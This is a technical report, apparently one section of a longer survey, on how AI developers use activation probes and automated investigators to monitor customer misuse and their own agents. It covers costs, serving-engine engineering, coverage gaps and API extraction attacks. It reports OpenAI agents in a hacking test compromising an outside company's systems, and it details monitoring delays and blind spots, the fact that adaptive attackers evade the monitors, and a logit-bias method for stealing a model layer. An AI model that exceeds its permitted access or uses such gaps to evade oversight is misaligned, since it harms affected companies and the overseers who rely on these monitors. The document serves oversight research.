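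A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

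Google has used these findings in deploying misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. But all the figures above come from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues do not give a flag rate for live traffic or say what happens to users when the production system flags their prompts.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors its own agents as well as its customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored much of its internal use, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It had full access to the models throughout, so the gap came from its choice of where to run its monitors.

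OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the expanded system. Activation classifiers, OpenAI's term for internal-state monitors, run on every token the model generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

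OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if both targets are met, an agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first flags its activity.

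OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for tests that involve tools, in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August 2026 it extended the requirement to all internal use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. That figure covers the whole system, including the investigators, and OpenAI does not say how much of it comes from the activation classifiers. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, which covers checking conversations for one class of misuse.

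The August post gives no detection or false-alarm rates and says a further post will provide details. The system has the same structure as the stack described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

### OpenAI's monitoring of customers

Developers also run activation classifiers on customer traffic to detect misuse. OpenAI first added them to detect cyber abuse with the GPT-5.6 models, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In higher-risk cases, according to the Astra system card, if the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the response if the check confirms the harm and otherwise resumes. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model.

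A broader two-stage monitor covers every conversation. First, fast classifiers, some of which read activations, check whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a second model reasons about what kind of threat, if any, the response presents, and blocks high-risk responses. Accounts that raise enough concern may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a review by a person who can suspend or ban them.

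OpenAI uses a separate system to monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself when customers use it. When Astra launched in September, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. The company describes this system as parallel to its internal one, but in describing the customer version it mentions only the conversation, the model's reasoning and its actions. It is unclear whether the customer version also uses activation classifiers. If it does not, it relies on written reasoning, which has become less revealing in Astra.

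The customer version of the monitor runs asynchronously, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. It can pause or end a conversation, but its coverage depends on which interface the customer uses. It does not cover Astra in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses interface, it checks requests that are not linked to earlier ones, but it cannot join them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

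### How many flags can people review?

A low flag rate can still produce more cases than people can examine. Suppose a developer handles ten million exchanges a day and its monitor flags 0.05% of them, as Anthropic's did. If each of those 5,000 flags took five minutes to review, the work would take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts, every day. Without the second stage, reviewers would have to examine the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, which is 550,000 exchanges and would take more than 5,700 shifts a day.

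Most of that effort would go to harmless conversations. If 50 of the ten million exchanges were serious attempts to cause harm and the monitor caught all of them, 99% of the flags would still be false alarms. Anthropic's system avoids this problem by automatically refusing flagged responses, so a false alarm annoys a user instead.

Pausing a large training run is far more expensive, which helps explain why OpenAI involves people there. But a single on-call team that spent its full 30 minutes on each alert could handle only 48 a day, about 1% of the flags in the example. OpenAI's automated investigators therefore have to dismiss nearly all flags before they reach a person, and the system's reliability depends on how well the investigators do this.

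### Who runs the monitor on another company's cloud?

Closed models sometimes run on another company's machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that AWS manages the machines and Anthropic's staff cannot access them. Any probe that reads Claude's activations on Bedrock therefore has to run inside serving software that AWS operates, though Anthropic would still have to supply the probe.

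It is not public whether a probe runs on Claude models served through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the rules for its most capable models on every cloud, states that real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic, but it does not specify whether they read activations. They may well do so, since Anthropic's own published design begins with a probe, but Bedrock customers have no confirmation. Hosts can also add their own filters. For example, Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for suspected child abuse images in requests to Claude.

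Developers can run probes even under contracts that forbid them from keeping customers' text. A probe can score an activation as the model computes it, and the developer can then discard the activation at once and keep only the result. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its no-retention agreements. Such contracts do prevent a developer from comparing requests over time, which is the only way to detect some campaigns of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the need for such comparisons as the reason for keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days.

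Who keeps that text, and who may read it, depends on how the customer buys the model:

| Route to Claude Fable 5 | Who operates the serving software | Who keeps the text | Who may review flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | A small group of approved reviewers |
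| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |

AWS describes Claude Platform on AWS as a third-party offering from Anthropic and recommends Bedrock to customers who need AWS to operate the machines. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported an argument by Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, that giving Anthropic access to retained data destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral place between customers and developers. AWS's *Data retention* now lists sharing with developers as a legacy setting. If customers still use that setting, AWS may review their text but does not pass it to the developer. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or its successors on Bedrock must let AWS keep and possibly review their text, unless they qualify for an exception.

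The rules differ by developer even within Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Claude Fable traffic for automated checks, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. These terms cover prompts and outputs and do not mention activations. A host that has the text and the weights could recompute the activations later, with little loss of accuracy if the results of Oldfield and colleagues carry over to these models. AWS describes the checks only as automated abuse detection, so they may use only text.

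Anthropic and OpenAI are both now trying to detect patterns without holding customers' text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the detection and the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff review them. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either approach could work with verdicts from probes, though neither company has said its service uses them.

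### What outsiders can check

An outside tester can send harmful and harmless requests to a system and count how many it refuses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for OpenAI. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. But a refusal may come from the model's training, a text classifier or a probe, and an ordinary user can't tell which.

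OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies more information by telling them which stages of the safeguards had blocked a request. None of them found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around safeguards. OpenAI calls this grey-box access, but the testers received only verdicts, which are much less informative than activations. They therefore could not train a better probe for comparison or examine directly whether the existing one relied on surface cues. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of Anthropic's system, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

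None of these testers can measure how the systems perform on live traffic. Only Anthropic can confirm that its system flags 0.05% of queries, and only OpenAI can confirm an overhead of 20%. Testers can still infer that a system that flags 0.05% of all queries does not wrongly flag much more than 0.05% of harmless ones, because nearly all traffic is harmless. They cannot infer a similar limit on the attacks it misses. Even the developer does not know that number, because an unflagged attack looks like any other conversation, and red-teaming provides only an indirect estimate.

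Researchers can rebuild the published methods on open-weight models because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed their formulas and training procedures. Tests of these rebuilt versions could show whether smoothing or MultiMax works in general, but not whether the probe on today's Claude or Gemini works well. They also could not show whether the developer reset the probe's thresholds after the last model update, which Shire and Kim found can matter a great deal. To check the deployed probe, an outsider needs either the developer's records or a way to run it on the current model.

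## What does monitoring cost, and what does serving software allow?

A probe's calculations take almost no compute. Most of the overhead comes from getting activations out of a busy serving engine. On GPUs, the processors that run most large language models, published tools slow the engine by between a few per cent and several-fold, depending mainly on whether they leave the engine's optimisations working.

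### The arithmetic

Guan and colleagues estimate the cost of a monitor by counting arithmetic operations. For a text of $L$ tokens, activations of $H$ numbers and a text monitor with $P$ parameters, the costs are roughly:

$$C_{\text{averaging probe}} \approx LH + 2H, \qquad C_{\text{text monitor}} \approx 2PL$$

The averaging probe sums $L$ activations of $H$ numbers each, then does one multiplication and one addition for each of the $H$ numbers in the average. The text monitor does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token.

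For a 1,000-token conversation with Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations each contain 8,192 numbers, the probe needs about 8.2 million operations (8,192,000 + 16,384). A text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs 16 trillion, about two million times as many. By the same formula, the 70-billion-parameter model itself needs about 140 trillion operations to process the conversation, so the text monitor adds about 11% to the computation and the probe adds less than a ten-millionth.

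More elaborate probes still take very little compute. A rolling-window probe needs about twice as many operations as the averaging probe, and an attention probe needs about four times as many. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter text monitor Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many operations as the rolling-window probe.

A text monitor also takes up GPU memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes with a text monitor on a small served model, Llama-3.2-3B. Peak memory was between 6.5 and 7.0 GB with probes attached, and 22.8 GB with Llama Guard 3 running as a separate check in front of the model.

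These savings depend on reading activations that the served model computes anyway. In a replay, someone runs the text through a second model to get that model's activations, so the whole computation is extra. A replay through a model with 32 billion parameters takes about four times as much arithmetic as the text monitor in the example.

Training a probe also takes resources, mostly storage. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the training activations to disk and reusing them, which makes it much faster to try new probe designs. This is practical because their probes read a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe read every layer, recommend recomputing the activations during training instead. Long prompts are difficult with either method. For a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 16 GB.

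### Reading the right numbers from a busy engine

Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a small function that runs each time a layer finishes. This is simple when a model handles one conversation at a time. It is much harder in an engine such as vLLM, as Khatri explains in describing the open-source monitoring library Undercurrent.

The first difficulty is matching the activations the hook receives to requests. vLLM uses continuous batching, so each step processes tokens from many requests together. Some requests are still having their prompts read in chunks, while others are generating one token per step. A layer's output is a single table with one unlabeled row per token. Suppose a step covers 512 tokens of request A's prompt and one token each from B and C, so that C is in row 514. In the next step, A needs only 300 more tokens and B has finished, so C moves to row 301. Undercurrent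 reads the engine's schedule at every step to work out which request each row belongs to and its position in that request. A monitor that got this wrong could cut off one customer because of another customer's request.

The hook also has to read the right quantity. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer leaves its last result for the next layer to add to the residual stream, because the next layer can combine that addition with another operation to save time. The layer therefore passes on its latest result and the running sum separately. A simple hook reads only the latest result, but the probe was trained on the total, so it would still return scores, but meaningless ones.

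Undercurrent adds the two lists together. Khatri checks this by running the same tiny models in vLLM and in Hugging Face Transformers, a standard research library, and requiring the activations to agree to within 0.1%. Reading the wrong list would give an error of around 100%.

The obstacle that affects speed most is the CUDA graph, a recording of all the GPU operations in a step. The engine replays this recording without rerunning the model's Python code, so it skips hooks, which are written in Python. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) solves this by switching vLLM to eager execution, in which Python launches each operation separately. Undercurrent also requires eager execution. The setting applies to the whole engine, so it slows every request, including unmonitored ones.

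### Stopping a response in time

An inline probe holds up generation while it works. Khatri gives the approximate delay per step as:

$$\Delta_{\text{inline}} \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

Here $m_e$ is the number of activations that probe $e$ reads in the step, $t_c$ is the time to copy one activation from the GPU to the CPU, and $t_{p,e}$ is the time the probe takes to score it. If a probe reads three layers, and each activation takes 0.05 milliseconds to copy and 0.15 to score, every token arrives 0.6 milliseconds later.

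An operator can cap this delay with a timeout, but then has to decide what happens when the probe exceeds it. A monitor that fails open lets the response continue unchecked, while one that fails closed stops the response, so an overloaded probe will cut off harmless conversations. Khatri considers failing closed appropriate for safety checks where unchecked output is worse than a truncated answer. After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and sends the operator a flag. The delay matters more in vLLM, where waiting for a probe holds up every request in the batch.

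Even if a monitor raises an alarm quickly, the model generates at least one more token after the one that triggered it, and perhaps a few more under heavy load, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. A host that can't accept this could hold back the newest tokens of every response until the monitor has checked them.

An asynchronous probe avoids these delays by receiving its activations through a queue. If the probe falls behind, the operator must choose between losing activations and slowing the model. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. When the queue could discard activations, the model generated at its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations in each run. Requiring the queue to keep every activation meant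 that the probe missed none, but throughput fell by 53%. The probe never checks tokens whose activations are discarded, so an operator who allows discarding needs to track how often it happens.

Khatri measured normal operation on a laptop CPU running GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. With up to eight probes attached, speed stayed within 7% of the unmonitored model's. This test was too noisy to measure the overhead, because the unmonitored speed varied by about 5% between runs and several monitored runs were faster. Timed directly, eight small neural-network probes running inline took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the model's 47-millisecond step. Khatri has published no GPU timings and warns that the share would be larger on a GPU, where steps are much shorter.

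Undercurrent's support for vLLM is still experimental. It works with only one minor version, 0.28, because it relies on undocumented parts of the engine. Khatri has validated it with a single worker (a process that runs the model on one GPU). It also doesn't work with vLLM's standard server command, so an operator has to build it into a custom server.

### How much does it slow a GPU?

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed GPU measurements in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, which presents a tool called DMI-Lib. They tested it on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin in the UK AI Security Institute's public code repository, includes a test on an older 30-billion-parameter model.

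| Tool | Test | Activations captured | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Batch jobs in Hugging Face Transformers | Seven points in every layer | 0.4–6.8% |
| Ordinary PyTorch hooks | Same | Same | 34–60% |
| DMI-Lib | Live requests in vLLM | Every layer | About 6% on average, at moderate load |
| vLLM Hook, early version | Live requests in vLLM | Every layer | 5–8 times the normal time per token |
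| TensorRT-LLM's debugging feature | Live requests | Every layer | About twice plain vLLM's time per token |
| vLLM-Lens | 1,000 completions in vLLM | One layer | About 20% |

DMI-Lib is fast because its copying operation is part of the CUDA graph. When the graph replays, it copies each chosen activation into a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate process then moves the data to the CPU while the model continues with the next step. Yu and colleagues found that without this arrangement, the overhead on a generation step rose from 5% to 64%, and nearly all of the increase came from losing the engine's optimisations.

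The connection between the GPU and the CPU limits how much data any such tool can export. When Yu and colleagues captured 325 quantities at once, including the full attention patterns, processing prompts took about seven to eight times as long as usual. Discarding the data from some requests reduced the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. A probe that reads one layer needs far less data, and it doesn't have to export activations if it runs on the GPU and sends out only its scores. Khatri lists this as a planned feature.

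The figures in the table are hard to compare because the models and workloads differ. For example, the 20% for vLLM-Lens comes from a large batch job that ran as fast as possible, while the 6% for DMI-Lib comes from moderate live traffic. The figures also include only the overhead of getting the activations. A probe that makes the engine wait for its result adds further delay. Plain vLLM took about 7 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on the H100, so the 1.28 milliseconds that Khatri's eight probes took on a laptop would add about 18%.

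The results for vLLM Hook are already out of date. The version that Yu and colleagues tested paused the model to copy activations and didn't work with CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a new version that keeps CUDA graphs by default and works with vLLM's standard server. It reports "only a small decoding overhead" but doesn't give a figure. The package includes an example that estimates, before an AI agent acts, whether its next step will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output.

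Monitoring overhead can therefore be low, and the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its whole system supports this. But attaching ordinary hooks to a production engine could reduce its speed by a third or more.

### Engine shortcuts that can mislead a monitor

Serving engines reduce computation in ways that change which activations exist and where, so a monitor has to account for each shortcut its host uses.

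Prefix caching avoids processing the same opening text twice. Many requests begin with the same text as an earlier request, such as a company's standing instructions or the previous turns of a conversation. The engine keeps the key-value cache for that text and starts at the first new token, so it doesn't recompute activations for the earlier tokens. This doesn't affect a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt. But a probe that uses the average or highest score across the whole prompt would miss a harmful request from an earlier turn unless the monitor had saved data from the first pass. For a linear probe, saving one score per token would be enough.

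In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The engine accepts the predictions up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the main model's choice and discards the rest, as AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* explains. Hosts have a strong reason to use it. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, says it can make generation two to five times faster, depending on the method, and vLLM (2025) notes that it works best when the GPUs are not fully busy.

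In speculative decoding, the main model also computes activations for guessed tokens that the engine later discards. A monitor that scores these tokens could flag words that never appear in the response, so it has to wait until the engine has decided which tokens to keep. *vLLM-Lens* deals with a similar problem by removing the activations of tokens that the engine processed but did not use. Speculative decoding also makes an inline monitor slower to react, because one pass can add several tokens to a response before the monitor has scored any of them.

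But speculative decoding has also made activations easier to reach. EAGLE3, a popular type of draft model, takes activations from three layers of the main model as input, so vLLM already had code to pass them along. Schmitt-Ulms describes how vLLM's built-in extraction feature reuses that code. It sets up a dummy draft model that stores the activations it receives and makes no real guesses, and a second component saves them to disk. vLLM manages these activations like the key-value cache, so they remain available when prefix caching skips recomputing earlier text.

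vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states is poorly suited to live monitoring. It saves activations only for prompt tokens, not for the tokens the model generates. Four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, which is too much to send back with a response. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users also have to disable chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into smaller pieces. And because the feature takes the draft model's place in vLLM's settings, a host would probably have to give up speculative decoding. The documentation recommends the feature for training draft models and for offline analysis. A host could still use it to check finished conversations by feeding each one back in as a prompt.

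Large models complicate monitoring further because they do not fit on one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama-3.3-70B take up 140 GB, but the H100 that Yu and colleagues used has 80 GB. Tensor parallelism divides the work of each layer among several GPUs. The GPUs combine their results after each part of the layer, so each has the same residual stream, and *vLLM-Lens* reads it from just one. Other quantities, such as those inside the attention step, stay divided. DMI-Lib records and labels each GPU's share so that users can reassemble the full quantities later.

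Pipeline parallelism instead puts different layers on different GPUs or machines. A probe that reads one layer has to run on, or receive data from, the machine that holds that layer. A probe that reads every layer, like the one Anthropic's researchers studied most closely, has to gather data from all the machines.

These problems have workable solutions even at the largest scale. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Kimi-K2.5 is an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and it was spread over four machines. Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib with tensor parallelism on up to four GPUs and found that it added 1.7–3.3% overhead. Undercurrent, however, does not run with more than one worker unless the operator overrides a check.

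### Do scores survive a change of hardware or settings?

Teams usually train a probe under one set of conditions and use it under another, and the activations then differ slightly even if the model and text are the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 from left to right, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. GPUs change the order depending on how many requests they process together, which varies on a busy server.

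Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this matters. The study used three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats. Khatri trained 768 usable probes to recognise either spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then compared each probe's verdicts on the same examples under different conditions:

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts that changed, all examples | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed |
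|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

When the text stayed the same, the probes' verdicts rarely changed. At the last prompt token, fewer than one in a thousand changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Most later changes happened because rounding had altered the model's choice of a token, after which the two runs produced different text. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. Rounding changes the model's choices more easily than the probe's verdicts because two tokens often have almost equal scores, while few examples lie so close to the probe's threshold.

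At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

Given these results, someone checking a past verdict should get nearly the same one by feeding the model the exact recorded text. Generating again from the original prompt may produce a different response and therefore a different verdict. When Khatri used four-byte numbers, which take more memory, changing the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts compared.

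One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely. Some of the model's activations are too large for float16, another two-byte format, and most of the stored values came out as "not a number". Checking whether such a value is above a threshold always returns false, so a monitor that relies on this check would never raise an alarm. The model's own token scores also failed, so an operator would probably notice, but a monitor should still check for invalid values.

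Rounding could affect real safety monitors more than these tests suggest. The tests used spam and sentiment, which are easy to classify, while a safety probe often has to separate similar requests at a very low false-alarm rate. The largest batch contained 16 requests, far fewer than a busy server may handle, and the study did not cover models split across GPUs. Rounding is still a much smaller threat to a probe than fine-tuning is.

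### What the operator needs

Training a probe takes far less work than building the software around it. Khatri trained toxicity probes for GPT-2 on a laptop in about four minutes per run, using 2,000 labelled comments. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, which is enough for a demonstration but not for a dependable monitor. On the software side, Undercurrent has about 10,800 lines of code plus 13,600 lines of tests, and DMI-Lib has about 11,000 lines, much of it written specifically for GPUs.

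A team that uses existing tools does not have to write this code, but it does need enough control over the engine to install a plugin in the processes that run the model, change the startup settings and decide when to upgrade. The timing of upgrades matters because these tools often depend on particular engine versions. Some settings may also worry a security team. For example, the sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* turns on a vLLM option whose name includes the words "allow insecure serialization".

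The team also needs someone who understands both the model and the engine. Ko and colleagues reduce the work by letting operators list the layers they want in a configuration file, but each file is specific to a model and a task. Someone still has to choose the layer and check after every upgrade that the plugin reads the right numbers. They should also set the threshold on text processed under production settings and test what happens when the probe is slow or fails.

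Monitoring also creates obligations towards users. Activations and verdicts derive from what people write, so Khatri recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it. An operator that stores activations for later analysis has to protect them as it would the conversations.

A small company can meet these requirements if it rents GPU servers and runs vLLM itself, but even skilled engineers may not be able to meet them with a managed service.

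## What can a customer do who reaches the model only through an API?

A customer who reaches a model only through an API gets its text but not its activations, so they cannot run an internal-state monitor on it. The customer could run the conversation through an open-weight model and probe that model instead, but this costs more than a good text monitor and has usually worked less well in researchers' tests. The provider, the company that sells the API access, can base its verdicts on the original activations, but the customer has little way to check those verdicts. For most deployers, limiting what the model can do is probably more useful than either approach.

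### What an API returns

According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for one of the company's main interfaces, a response can contain text, a refusal and tool calls. The customer can also request a few extras, such as the sources behind a web search or the log-probability of each output token (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), but not activations. The example responses in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* also contain no activations, only text, tool calls, a reason for stopping and token counts.

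| Output | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text and tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | On request | None in the example responses |
| The model's reasoning | An encrypted copy, and sometimes a summary | A summary on request |
| Safety results | Refusals, and moderation scores on request | Refusals, usually with a policy category |
| Activations | Not among the optional outputs | None in the example responses |

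The customer can store OpenAI's encrypted reasoning and send it back on the next turn, but cannot read it. OpenAI and Google also sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text for uses such as search. These come from separate models, so they do not show what the chat model computed.

Token probabilities are the closest an API customer can get to internal access, and Oldfield and colleagues found them a good guide to whether a hint had swayed the model. They can also reveal changes that a provider has not announced. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model used for its scores from only 20 log-probabilities, obtained in one API call. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used a four-byte format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. A customer who noticed a change in format would know to recheck the thresholds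 of its own monitors.

### Why providers withhold activations

Protecting the model from copying is probably the strongest reason. Even token probabilities have given away more than providers intended. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the public API for under $20. That layer turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

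$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ is the layer's table of weights and $z$ is the list of scores. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while an activation has only a few thousand numbers, so most of the scores can be calculated from the rest. Suppose a toy model has activations of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its four tokens get the scores $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt. An outsider who collects enough of these lists finds that only two numbers vary independently, and so learns the length of the activation. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent values stopped growing at 2,048, the true length of its activations. The same calculation recovers $W$, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

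No production API returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, $R$. They could then calculate each token's original score relative to that of $R$:

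$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The $y$ values are the log-probabilities that the API returned. If the bias is 20 and the log-probabilities are −1.5 for the token and −9.5 for $R$, the token's original score was 12 below that of $R$. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the full list of scores relative to $R$.

Finding the width of two GPT-3.5 models cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked the researchers not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also noted that customers could use the same redundancy to check for certain kinds of model update.

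Google changed its API after the researchers reported the problem, and OpenAI followed in March 2024. A companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that both companies restricted requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. The attack is still possible but more expensive. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

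The stolen layer had no immediate practical use, and the method does not extend to a second layer. Activations would reveal much more. Those from a single response would show the model's width, and a competitor could train its own model to reproduce the activations at each layer it received. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker cannot determine the final layer's coordinates from outputs alone, but someone who also had the last activations would have those coordinates.

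Activations would also carry information about text that the provider hides, including its own instructions and the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic uses classifiers to refuse requests to reproduce that reasoning in an answer, and its *Refusals and fallback* explains that customers pay for these refusals even when the model has written nothing. A company that protects written reasoning this way is unlikely to release the activations behind it. Attackers could also use activations to train a copy of the provider's probe and test attacks against it.

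Bandwidth is a weaker reason. For a model with activations of 8,192 numbers, one layer comes to:

$$8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 16{,}384 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A token of English text is about four bytes, so this is about 4,000 times as much data as the text. At 50 tokens per second, one response would need about 6.6 megabits per second, roughly as much as a video stream. That is manageable for one customer but expensive across millions, and sending all the layers would take 80 times as much bandwidth in a model like Llama-3.3-70B. But a provider could send only the average activation for each conversation, which takes 16 kilobytes and is all that an averaging probe needs.

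### Turning activations back into text

Privacy is another reason for caution, because someone who has the model's weights can recover the text from one layer's activations by trial and error. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can try every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keep the one whose activation matches, and repeat this for each later token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a text of 1,000 tokens takes at most 100 million trials, which is a lot of computing but feasible. The search works as long as different texts produce different activations, which is very likely because each activation contains thousands of numbers.

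An attacker without the weights could train a second model to predict text from activations. If an API returned activations, any customer could create the training data by submitting text and recording the activations returned for it. Anthropic's translators already describe activations in English, though they do not produce a transcript.

This matters less when the activations go back to the customer who sent the text, since that customer already has it. The danger is that someone will assume activations are harmless and pass them to an outside monitoring company or store them for years.

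### Replaying the conversation through another model

For an API customer, a replay has five steps:

1. The customer chooses an open-weight model to act as the reader and trains a probe on its activations, using labelled conversations.
2. The customer records each prompt and response that passes through the API.
3. The reader processes the recorded conversation in one pass, without writing anything.
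4. The probe scores the reader's activations.
5. The customer compares the score with a threshold, ideally one set on earlier replays from the same API model, and blocks the response or sends it for review.

Guan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B as the reader, using the probes they had trained for it. They replayed conversations from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. The table gives the results for complete responses, with thresholds meant to produce 5% false alarms. The text monitors read the conversations directly.

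| Monitor | AUROC, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Caught / false alarms | AUROC, Qwen3-4B | Caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window probe, by replay | 0.962 | 84.7% / 6.7% | 0.887 | 56.4% / 3.2% |
| Averaging probe, by replay | 0.844 | 24.1% / 6.3% | 0.784 | 26.9% / 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.968 | 86.2% / 6.7% | 0.955 | 85.3% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.978 | 92.9% / 9.8% | 0.916 | 81.4% / 12.4% |

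Both text monitors had a higher AUROC than every replayed probe. The averaging probe declined most. It had the best AUROC of any probe on the reader's own responses, but missed about three quarters of the harmful replayed responses. The Qwen3-4B result is particularly discouraging because the probes did worse even though the replay included the model's hidden reasoning, which the text monitors did not get. An API customer usually wouldn't have that reasoning either.

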